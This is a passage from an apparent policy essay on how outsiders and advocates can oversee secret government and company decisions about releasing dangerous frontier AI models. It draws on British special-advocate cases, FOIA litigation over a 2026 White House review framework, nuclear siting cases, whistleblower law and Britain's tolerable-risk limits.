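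The court applied this to each detainee separately. Some had received specific allegations, such as meetings with named suspects at stated times and places, and could answer them. Two had been told little beyond the allegation that they belonged to extremist groups. Two others knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorism and saw evidence about the money, but the evidence linking it to terrorism was closed. The court found that Britain had violated the rights of these four.

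In *Home Secretary v AF (No 3)*, Britain's highest court applied the rule to control orders, which could confine a suspect at home for most of the day. The nine judges held that a suspect must receive the gist of the allegations, meaning enough information to give effective instructions, even if the sources and details stay secret. General assertions are not enough where the case depends solely or decisively on closed evidence.

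The ruling required ministers to either disclose enough to provide a gist or give up the order. In AF's own case, the Home Secretary gave up the order. The requirement does not apply everywhere. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that a Home Office employee who had lost his security clearance and was claiming discrimination had no automatic right to the same level of detail, since his liberty was not at stake.

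### The biosecurity board and the H5N1 papers

When the question is whether to publish a dangerous finding at all, a cleared representative may need scientific knowledge more than legal skill. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on research that could be misused to cause harm, faced this question in 2011. The health secretary appoints its members, most of whom are scientists.

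Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely passed from person to person. The teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The papers were unpublished but not classified, and the board had no power to suppress them.

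In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals held the papers back while governments looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them. The governments could not find one quickly, because officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and nobody knew how to stop so many recipients from passing the details on.

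Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board examined revised versions of both papers. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, and members heard that knowing the mutations might help health workers recognise dangerous strains in the wild. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad.

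The reversal could reflect good judgment or weakness. The board had new facts, and it explained both recommendations in public, which allowed outsiders to dispute them. But board member Michael Osterholm complained that organisers had designed the March meeting to produce a vote in favour of publication. Also, no member had the job of representing people who might catch the flu. The members could assess the virus better than almost anyone, but Dahl would have said this gave them no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

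An AI company could use a similar board to decide how much of a capability finding to publish. The company would need to decide in advance who may receive the full version, since a recommendation to share details "with those who need them" is of little use without a list of recipients, a secure way to send the details and a penalty for leaks.

### Companies, allies and states as substitutes

Deeks (2020) thinks the usual overseers of secret decisions (congressional committees, federal courts, and leakers or whistleblowers) are too weak, and in *Secrecy Surrogates* proposes adding technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies. Deeks says the executive needs these outsiders because they have expertise on national security targets and sometimes control them. If the NSA wants to watch a foreign hacker on a company's servers, it may have to ask the company, which can refuse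 or demand a better reason. Unlike a leaker, the company can do this without revealing the secret. Deeks acknowledges that this power lasts only as long as the executive needs the help.

Her later book, *The Double Black Box* (2025), applies the idea to the government's own use of AI. The first box is classification, which prevents outsiders from seeing how officials decide. Inside it is a second box, an AI system whose reasoning nobody can fully follow. In her article for Just Security, Deeks recommends a law modelled on the one for covert action, requiring the executive to report high-risk uses of AI to Congress. She also wants agencies to review such uses together and government lawyers to be involved early enough to ask whether a task needs AI at all.

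Events in 2026 tested these substitutes. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which is the kind of resistance Deeks hoped for. Anthropic says the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk because of this refusal, while the administration said the dispute was about procurement and national security. Either way, other companies could see what might happen to them if they refused. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noticed this by the time it agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

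Companies are also poor substitutes when the secret is about their own products. The developer of a dangerous model may want to hide it for the same reasons the officials do, or to release it when the officials would rather wait, but in either case it doesn't represent the patient. The companies appear to have accepted months of silence about encryption, though VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them agreed to the NSA's request to pause their research.

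Allied governments have their own experts and voters. After the NSA's warning in December, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that organisations must meet the deadlines for new encryption "because of the new discovery", according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. This gave the public a second opinion from people who had seen secret evidence. But British officials depend on the NSA for much of their intelligence. They confirmed its account without adding details that would help a hospital choose what to replace.

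State attorneys general look more promising. Voters elect them in 43 states, and they already sue companies on behalf of residents. The FRONTIER Act would let them receive incident reports and outside assessments and take developers to court, but it would give them no right to the NSA's classified results. If an attorney general thought a company had blacked out too much of an assessment, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review the redactions, and Commerce, not the attorney general, would make the decision. The bill would also take power from state legislatures by stopping states from writing their own safety rules for developers.

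### An advocate for the public in model reviews

None of these people has the job of arguing, during a review, for those a model might harm. A public advocate could do that. The advocate would be a lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance and a small staff, and would take part in the government's review of a frontier model. The idea is untried, and the British experience suggests several ways it could go wrong.

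The hardest problem is deciding whom to represent. A special advocate has one client, who wants to go free, but a model review affects millions of people who want different things. For example, a release that endangers a hospital's patients may protect a small bank's customers. An advocate who tries to balance those interests is doing the same job as the officials who already weigh costs and benefits.

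The advocate should probably have a narrower duty, to argue for people who face serious harm and have nobody else to represent them. The developer and its partners can make the case for release themselves. When two unrepresented groups want opposite things, the advocate should say so and present both cases, or ask for a second advocate. The law would also have to specify whether this duty covers foreigners. A patient in Nairobi and a patient in Ohio have the same interest in repairing a flaw that affects them both, but an advocate for the Nairobi patient might have to oppose the NSA if it wanted to leave the flaw unrepaired for spying abroad.

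The advocate could at least find out in advance what people want. Special advocates take instructions before they see the closed evidence. A public advocate could likewise meet patients' groups, hospital technicians and small banks every few months, and ask how long they would need to replace various systems or what risks they would accept in exchange for earlier repairs. If these regular questions covered many possible dangers, they would not reveal which one was real.

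To be useful, the advocate would need to see the test results, the threshold, the review's rules and the proposed list of trusted partners. The advocate should be able to request another test, object in writing and receive a written answer. Deeks (2019) notes in *Secret Reason-Giving* that having to give public reasons can improve decisions and deter abuse. Reasons given in secret have less of this effect, but having to answer a well-informed opponent still constrains an official. If the advocate and the official still disagreed, the advocate could take the objection to the intelligence committees.

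A veto would go too far, because it would let one unelected person keep a useful tool from everybody. The government cannot block a release under the June order, and a power to delay one for, say, two weeks would need a new law. Without such a law, a developer could avoid the advocate by not submitting its model, and officials could do so by making requests outside the formal review, as they did with GPT-5.6.

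The advocate's independence would depend on who could end the appointment. After the removals of 2025, a fixed term no longer seems to protect a presidential appointee from dismissal. The Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, might be better placed to appoint the advocate, having a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. The executive would still control security clearances, so the law should require a written reason for refusing or withdrawing the advocate's clearance, and the prompt appointment of a new advocate.

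Giving one more person access slightly increases the risk of a leak. The increase matters more for a classified threshold that few people know than for a company's own results, since at least 200 employees at Anthropic already see its full Risk Reports.

The advocate would have little value to the public without a gist. Another article in Just Security, on the government's own security-related AI, points to a useful model. Officials must review significant opinions of the surveillance court and declassify as much as they can, and the published versions usually describe the surveillance, any rule-breaking and the legal reasoning. Where redactions would leave a document unintelligible, the article recommends an unclassified summary. For a hypothetical model that can break into hospital networks, the possibilities might look like this:

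| Subject | Too vague to use | Possible gist | Too dangerous to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It has advanced cyber capabilities | It can break into networks like those of many small hospitals without expert help | The flaws it used and how |
| How sure the testers are | Officials are monitoring the situation | It succeeded in 3 of 10 realistic tests, and testers disagree about whether its safeguards will hold | The test tasks |
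| The risk officials accepted | The risk is acceptable | Attacks on small hospitals may increase for six months, but officials think faster repairs are worth it | Which hospitals are least protected |
| The advocate's objection | The advocate took part | The advocate wanted a longer delay, and officials refused because rivals will soon have similar models | The intelligence about those rivals |

The British standard is to give people enough information to instruct an advocate, which does not fit people who are not parties to a case. A reasonable substitute would be enough information to take precautions and to judge how much risk officials accepted on other people's behalf. The third row matters most for that judgment, and it contains the least technical detail.

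For some secrets, any gist that met this standard would reveal too much. For example, telling hospitals which family of encryption to replace may show attackers where to look. In Britain, a minister who refuses to disclose the gist may lose the control order, but officials who refuse to explain a model review would face no penalty. A law creating the advocate could discourage refusals, for instance by sending each one to both parties' leaders on the intelligence committees and making it expire after 90 days unless officials justify it again.

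## How outsiders can force information out

People without a security clearance can ask the government for its records, sue officials who ignore a danger, or wait for an insider to speak. They can do this without the consent of whoever is keeping the information secret, but officials and companies have many ways to resist.

### From a records request to a judge

The Freedom of Information Act gives any person the right to ask a federal agency for its records, according to a Department of Justice guide. The requester doesn't have to be American or give a reason. The act doesn't apply to Congress or private companies, so nobody can use it to make Anthropic hand over a test report, but anyone can ask an agency for a copy it holds.

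Suppose an administrator at a rural hospital wants the government's evaluation of a new model. The process goes like this:

1. The administrator describes the records in writing. Naming the model, the agency and the month helps, because staff may reject a request that is too vague to search for.
2. The agency searches the records it already has. It need not write new ones or answer questions.
3. Staff check each record against nine exemptions. They should withhold material only if they can foresee harm to something an exemption protects, or if another law forbids its release. They must release any part they can reasonably separate from the rest.
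4. The agency sends its decision. FOIA Wiki's *FOIA Basics* gives the usual limit as 20 working days, but notes that large requests often take months or years.
5. The administrator can appeal within the agency, which has another 20 working days to respond, according to the National Law Review. After that, the administrator can sue.
6. In court, the agency normally produces a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case. This is an itemised list that describes each withheld record and gives the exemption claimed and the reason for it.
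7. A judge considers the matter afresh. The agency has to justify its secrecy, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado noted in one such case. The judge can read the records privately and order their release.

The delays have become worse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that agencies received a record 1.7 million FOIA requests in the last fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. A hospital that needs information about a model released next month will rarely get it in time.

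Four of the exemptions matter most for frontier AI.

| Exemption | What it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified information | Officials must have classified it properly |
| 3 | Information that another law tells agencies to withhold | That law must leave the agency no choice, or say what kind of information to withhold |
| 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential business information from outside the government | The owner must normally keep the information private |
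| 5 | Internal communications that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as drafts and legal advice | It generally does not cover a policy that the agency has adopted |

Exemption 5 exists partly so that staff can argue frankly before a decision. An agency could normally withhold an official's memo proposing a stricter test, but not the rules it finally adopts, because it could otherwise govern by secret law. As an exception, communications with the President and close advisers can stay secret even after a decision.

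Judges are much more cautious about classified records. They usually accept an official's sworn explanation if it is detailed and plausible, because they doubt their own ability to predict damage to national security.

### The suit over the White House framework

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) to four agencies on August 7, a few days after the White House confirmed that its framework for reviewing models was complete. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, and for the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it.

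Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its request. Agencies must do so when a requester's main work is informing the public and the public urgently needs the information. They have ten days to decide whether a request qualifies. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce and Treasury departments missed that deadline. The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the group to resend the request by another route. The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days because it had "limited resources". This is believable for a small office. Its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) mentions one full-time contract specialist, with the office's lawyers helping when necessary.

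Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked for the records by the end of the month. Courts sometimes set such deadlines when records would otherwise come too late to be useful. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites a 2006 order to release records on the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping, which Congress was then examining. The group argued that its request was similarly urgent because officials would apply the framework to one new model after another before anyone outside could read it.

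The two sides reached an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises documents the nonprofit posted, reports that the nonprofit narrowed its request in a joint filing on September 15. It still wanted the framework's text, the terms GOLD EAGLE offered to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. It dropped its broader request for the names of every company that had joined, been invited or been considered.

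ONCD answered for all four agencies on October 30, twelve weeks after the original request. It had found 30 records (60 pages) and released none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that officials withheld the records despite the September agreement.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
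| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

### What the index revealed

Outsiders still learned from the index that the framework has a title and a date and is only seven pages long. A member of Congress can now ask for the document by name, and officials would find it hard to reply that it is unfinished.

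The dates of the messages show that officials were clearing partners for early access by June 25, five weeks before they finished the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. OpenAI had said that it shared its partners' names with the government for GPT-5.6. Bot Mutiny's summary of the index describes partners as "cleared" for access, which fits better with reports that officials approved them. The index does not show how many names officials rejected.

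The government withholds the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. So a hospital's best route to early access may be to become a customer of an AI company. A rural hospital that buys its software from a small local supplier would probably not be on any of these lists, however badly it needed the help.

The index also lists no record of the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE. Officials pointed only to the draft order for the legal authority behind both schemes, and they wrote that draft nine days before President Trump signed the final version. A fuller legal analysis may not exist, or the search may have missed it.

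### Whether the refusal would survive in court

The claim that the framework is classified is surprising. Protect Democracy had said it was not asking for classified information, based on the wording of the June order and a White House official's remark in August that unclassified things need not be broadcast. The official may have been careless, only some passages may be classified, or someone may have classified the document after the request arrived. President Obama's order on classification allows documents to be classified after a request, but only one at a time and under the direction of the agency's head, its deputy head or the senior official responsible for classification.

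Officials had also gone through the framework with industry staff on August 4. If it was already classified, only people with a clearance and a need to know could lawfully have seen the classified parts. A judge might reasonably ask whether everyone at those meetings had a clearance.

Exemption 5 seems a weak basis for withholding the framework too. The document describes a finished policy, and officials discussed it with outside companies. The government can argue that it is a presidential communication, but in 2013 a federal judge rejected a similar argument and ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid. That directive was unclassified and officials had distributed it widely, so the precedent will help less if the framework really is classified.

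For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects details of cyber threats and defences that companies share with agencies. A set of rules written by officials does not sound like either kind of information, although a passage in it might qualify.

The government has a better case for hiding the partners' names, because companies often keep customer lists confidential. But that reason doesn't apply to any partner that has already announced its access.

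The hardest claim to believe is that officials cannot safely release a single sentence from any of the 60 pages. Part of the framework's outline is already public in the June order, and agencies have partially released AI records before. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2021), one of the four agencies in this suit, released 83 pages of records connected with a national commission on AI after removing some passages. Cato Institute's *The FBI Built Secret AI “Election” Investigation Rules* (2026) describes how the FBI released 34 of 41 pages in October, including part of a paper on AI-generated election material. But the FBI blacked out the sentence readers most needed to see, which listed what would lead agents to investigate. A partial release of the framework could also omit what readers most need.

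A judge could read all 60 pages in an afternoon, but a case can take years to reach that point. In November 2026, four years after the first request, a court dismissed a suit over the Justice Department's analysis of a possible central bank digital currency. Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump’s DOJ Protecting Biden’s CBDC Plan?* (2026) reports that the department refused to release the analysis partly because it was legal advice. The court in the AI case does not appear to have ruled on the exemptions by early December.

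### Two cases about hazards near people's homes

Outsiders can sue for existing records. Residents near dangerous sites have also sued to make officials study a danger in the first place. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major projects and normally to publish their findings.

In the 1970s the US Navy built 48 ammunition bunkers at West Loch, in Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. The bunkers could hold nuclear weapons, but the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it would put any there. Local groups sued in 1978, arguing that the Navy's assessment left out the risk of a nuclear accident close to homes and to several airfields, including Honolulu's main airport. An appeals court tried to protect both the secret and the residents by ordering a "hypothetical" study of the effects of storing nuclear weapons there,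 which the Navy could do without admitting that any would arrive.

The Supreme Court rejected this solution in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). It reasoned that the environmental law's aim of making officials consider the effects of their plans is separate from its aim of informing the public. The law leaves publication to the Freedom of Information Act, whose first exemption covered the location of nuclear weapons, so the Navy did not have to publish. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it still had to study the consequences for its own use. But a court could not check whether it had done so without revealing whether such a proposal existed.

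The residents therefore still benefited from a legal duty they could not enforce. This is better than nothing, because a conscientious officer may follow the law even when no judge will check, and an inspector general could ask to see the study. But a careless officer would have had little to fear from the people living nearby.

Residents near the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California got further. In December 2001 the plant's owner applied to store used fuel there in concrete and steel casks. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the environmental review to cover a terrorist attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused. It argued that an attack was too remote from its decision to license the site, that nobody could calculate its probability, that the law did not require a worst-case study, and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss security.

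A federal appeals court rejected all four arguments in 2006. The commission was already working hard to prevent attacks, so it was odd to call them too remote to consider. Officials could describe a risk in words even if they could not put a number on it, and they could study an attack without assuming the worst possible one. On secrecy, the court read the Hawaii case as allowing the commission to withhold a study's results, but not to skip the study. It added that residents might have useful information even if the commission could tell them little.

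In 2007 the commission's staff published a supplement concluding that a serious release of radiation was unlikely and that the nearest resident would probably receive a dose below 5 rem, even in the most severe scenarios the staff found plausible. The details of those scenarios stayed secret. Mothers for Peace wanted a closed hearing where its representatives could examine and challenge them, but the commission refused. In 2011 the same appeals court upheld the refusal and found the study adequate.

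So the residents won the right to a study and to a public account of its conclusion, but not the right to test the evidence. From the published figure of five rem, families could at least understand what level of risk officials considered insignificant. Five rem is the normal yearly limit for an American nuclear worker and 50 times the limit for public exposure from a licensed site's ordinary operation.

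The duty is weaker outside the western states the court covers. In 2009 another appeals court ruled that the commission did not have to consider terrorism in its environmental review of a plant in New Jersey. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies' choices about what to include in such reviews.

Federal law places no comparable duty on officials who review AI models. The June order directs them to measure a model's cyber abilities but does not require them to study who might be harmed if they allow its release. Congress could require such a study, and the nuclear cases suggest that secrecy would not be a good excuse for omitting it. But a law without a publication requirement might leave patients uninformed, as the residents of Pearl Harbor were, so it should at least require a public conclusion like the one the Diablo Canyon residents received.

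### Whom an AI worker may tell

An employee who has seen a dangerous result can bypass all these procedures, but the law protects only some disclosures to some people. The best-known protection specific to AI, in California's SB 53, covers workers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken that law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

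The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is about the same threshold that OpenAI's framework uses for severe harm. An engineer worried about stolen psychiatric notes might therefore have no protection under this part of the law. A salesperson who learned of a much worse danger might not qualify either, because of their job. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal.

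Federal law protects whistleblowers only in some situations. Employees can report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which would help if a company lied to investors about a safety test. Many employees of federal contractors can tell a member of Congress or an inspector general about a serious danger to public health or safety connected with a federal contract. The trade secrets immunity described earlier can also protect confidential reports. But these rules leave out many dangers that are lawful and unrelated to investors or a government contract. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024, shortly after a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Under those agreements, departing staff who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it would not enforce that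 provision.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or their own managers. A worker who lost their job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not use an employment contract to remove these rights. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress acts.

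Neither the California law nor the Senate bill specifically protects a worker who tells a journalist. They also would not clearly protect someone who warned a hospital directly, even though the hospital may be the only organisation that can move its patients' records in time.

There are even fewer options when the information is classified. An engineer with a clearance who learns the NSA's threshold cannot lawfully give it to California's attorney general or to most members of Congress. An urgent concern about intelligence work usually goes first to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although an inspector general had found it credible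 and urgent. The committees received it only after the inspector general told them it existed and the dispute became public.

Someone who gives classified information to the press can go to prison. The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and a separate law covers classified information about codes and ciphers. Someone who revealed a classified finding about a weakness in encryption might face charges under both.

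### What leaks can and cannot do

The public has learned more about the White House framework from leaks than from the lawsuit. Protect Democracy summarises what people briefed on the framework told Axios. It reportedly covers only closed models, which developers do not publish for download, and only those with advanced abilities that could threaten national security. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment and log all access, while the company's employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

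If this is right, the review does not help a hospital facing an attacker who uses a downloadable model. That is a major gap, and telling the public about it would probably not help an attacker, who can already look up which models are available. The leak gave people something important to object to and created very little risk.

Anonymous sources choose what to pass on, and readers rarely know why. For example, a source at Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, but an official gave a different account. In court papers for a lawsuit about government secrecy, Protect Democracy stated the disputed 90-minute deadline as fact and said that the models went offline within that time, which they did not.

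Leaked documents are easier to check than remarks, though a leaker can also choose which ones to release. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave thousands of pages of internal research to regulators, Congress and the press. Facebook complained that news reports had picked out misleading parts. It could have answered that complaint well by publishing more of the research. Even without that, outsiders could compare the leaked documents with the company's earlier public statements.

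Reality Winner's case shows how a leak can do good and also harm the leaker. In 2017 Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, sent a news site a classified report on Russian attempts to hack a supplier of election software. After the site published the report, North Carolina, which used the supplier's products, opened an investigation. Officials responsible for protecting an election had learned of a threat from the press. Winner was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

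A leak can also expose a method that defenders depend on. After the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known the Japanese fleet's plans in advance. A careful reader could have guessed from this that Americans had broken Japan's naval code. Japan seems not to have noticed, but the newspaper's editors could not have been sure that it would miss the story. Prosecutors sought charges, but the Navy would not explain the damage to a grand jury, because that would have confirmed the secret.

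An AI engineer who leaked the name of a weak encryption algorithm would be taking a similar gamble. Leaking that officials have left hospitals uninformed for six months would be much safer, and might force the officials to issue a proper warning.

Companies and agencies are likely to respond to a leak by showing the next finding to fewer people. If Anthropic let only 20 employees see its full Risk Report, instead of at least 200, a leak would be less likely, but it would also be less likely that a colleague would notice a mistake and object.

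## Public input that does not need the secrets

A decision about a dangerous model depends partly on what risks other people are willing to accept. They can say what they would accept without learning any secret, so this kind of input doesn't require records requests, lawsuits or leaks.

### Three questions in one decision

Suppose a company wants to release a model that can break into hospital networks. Whoever decides has to answer three questions:

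1. How much risk should patients and others have to tolerate in return for the model's benefits?
2. What rule puts that answer into practice? For example, a developer might have to hold back any model that lets an amateur shut down a hospital until software makers have had 60 days to repair the flaws it can find.
3. Does this particular model break the rule?

Deciding how much risk to tolerate requires only a rough idea of what might go wrong and what people would gain, although judging a particular model always requires sensitive facts, such as its test results. Officials can also write most of a rule in public, though they may want to keep some measurements secret.

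One way to ask the public is through a citizens' assembly, a type of mini-public in which citizens chosen by lot study a question, hear experts and give a considered judgment. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, because they are slow, lack specialist knowledge and might spread dangerous information. Officials have to act fast in an emergency, but an assembly can set limits on their actions in advance.

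The encryption weaknesses of 2026 show how this could work. In the spring, an assembly could have considered how long officials may stay silent about a flaw in something hospitals rely on, and what they must tell hospitals in the meantime. Officials could have applied its answers in the autumn without telling the assembly about encryption.

### Sizewell B and the limits on nuclear risk

Britain has published limits on the risk that an industrial plant may impose on other people. They came out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. The inquiry ran from January 1983 to March 1985, according to the catalogue entry in Statewatch's *SIZEWELL B PUBLIC INQUIRY*. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie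 the evaluation of risk".

Until then, officials had mostly left such questions to experts. Many experts believed that the figures were too uncertain and difficult for most people, or that discussing them would only stir up objections. HSE nevertheless published its guidelines on February 4, 1988, and a minister described them to the House of Lords as "a contribution to public discussion" (Hansard, 1988). The commission that oversees HSE invited comments and published all of them that November. Michael Barnes led a second public inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, which also examined the guidelines. HSE revised them in 1992.

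The revised version of HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) gives these yearly risks of death for one person:

| Yearly risk | What it means | A similar risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | Working in the riskier jobs in mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
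| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for members of the public near a new nuclear station | Dying in an accident at work in the safest industries |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable, so the operator need not pay to reduce it further | Being electrocuted at home |

If a plant's risk to the public is between the limit of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million, its operator must still make that risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This means spending money on safety until the cost of any further measure would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

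Members of the public did not choose these numbers and had only modest influence on them. HSE started from the risks that British workers already ran and judged that other people should face at most a tenth as much. Barnes then proposed the stricter figure for new stations. But anyone could now look up the limit, compare it with the estimate for a local plant and object. HSE wrote that the final judgment belonged to "the people who have to bear the risks". The idea of tolerable risk is still central to the framework used by ONR, Britain's present nuclear regulator.

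The limits were also enforceable, because a nuclear operator needed a licence and inspectors could read all its safety analyses and stop it from starting a reactor. An American AI developer needs no licence, so compliance with a published limit on AI risk would depend on the developer's goodwill unless Congress gave someone similar powers.

### Applying the limits to an AI catastrophe

The following calculation is only an illustration. The British limits do not apply to AI, and nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably.

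Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill 1% of people, and that everyone is equally exposed to it. If it has a probability p of happening in any year, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is p × 0.01. The highest probability that keeps this within the limit of 1 in 10,000 is:

p = 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01, or 1 in 100 a year

For the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in 1 million, it is:

p = 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year

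One per cent of the world's population is about 83 million people, roughly the number who died in the Second World War. A 1 in 100 chance each year of that many deaths adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. Few people would call that risk tolerable, yet it just meets the limit, because the limit is based on the danger to one person, regardless of how many others would die at the same time.

| Share of people killed | Deaths worldwide | Most often it could happen under the 1 in 10,000 limit | Frequency that would be broadly acceptable |
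|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 83,000 | 10 times a year | Once in 10 years |
| 1% | 83 million | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 100% | 8.3 billion | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1 million years |

HSE dealt with this by considering the risk to an individual separately from "societal risk", the danger that a large accident poses to society as a whole. It compared nuclear accidents with disasters that Britain already guarded against. Safety improvements at the fuel and chemical plants on Canvey Island, near London, had cut the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000. Engineers had designed the Thames Barrier to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the most that people would tolerate for a major disaster, and that they might reasonably demand a lower risk where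 they had a choice. The imaginary AI catastrophe could be ten times as likely as that and still meet the individual limit, though its death toll would be more than 50,000 times the Canvey casualty figure. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, still charts the two kinds of risk separately.

HSE also warned against looking at one plant at a time, because any reactor in a national programme could cause the accident. Likewise, if ten AI developers each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be nearly 10%.

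An average can hide the people in most danger. HSE pointed out that a national average for the risk of hang-gliding is meaningless, because most people never do it. In an attack on hospital networks, a patient on a ventilator could face thousands of times the average risk. A limit on deaths also would not protect patients from having their psychiatric notes sold. If officials asked the public about AI risk, they would have to ask about the most exposed people, the size of the worst disaster and harms other than death.

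### Whether values and facts come apart

Some people doubt that citizens can settle the values first and leave the facts to experts. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the numerical study of risk, held that risk analysis itself has to interpret the public's attitudes and values.

The British guidelines contain an example. A person who dies of cancer caused by radiation typically loses about 15 years of life, and one who dies in an accident loses about 35. HSE noted that an analyst could therefore count the cancer death as 15/35, or about 0.43, of an accidental death. No experiment can show whether an older person's death matters less, so this adjustment requires a value judgment, even though it looks technical.

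AI developers make similar choices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but use different baselines. One baseline might be what criminals can already do with competitors' models. If every developer used it, each new model might add little risk while the total kept growing. Patients might care much more about the total.

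Facts also affect what risks people will accept. HSE adopted Barnes's stricter figure partly because builders of new stations could achieve it. If they couldn't have, the figure would have amounted to a ban on new stations, and people might have chosen differently. Citizens therefore need to know roughly what AI's benefits are and what more safety would cost before they can sensibly say how much risk is tolerable, and companies hold much of that information.

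This objection rules out consulting citizens only once, to ask for a number. It is much weaker against Britain's approach, in which officials proposed figures and gave their reasons, other people criticised the proposals, and officials revised the figures. Experts could also list the value judgments in their calculations without revealing secrets, including the choice of baseline, which deaths they count and how cautious their estimates are.

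The objection is harder to answer when a secret fact would change people's minds. Officials might know, for example, that a hostile government will have a similar model within two months, which would weaken the case for a long delay. Citizens could still give conditional answers, such as "wait six months, unless a rival will have the same ability sooner". But they would have to trust officials to say honestly whether the exception applied.

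### Public rules and secret tests

Even a clear answer about tolerable risk is useful only once someone turns it into a rule. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments set a goal of defining, with input from civil society and others, when the risks from frontier AI would be severe. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that there was still no published set of thresholds that everyone accepts. The companies' own thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for never stating how much risk it accepts, and recommends giving a maximum probability and severity for each kind of harm.

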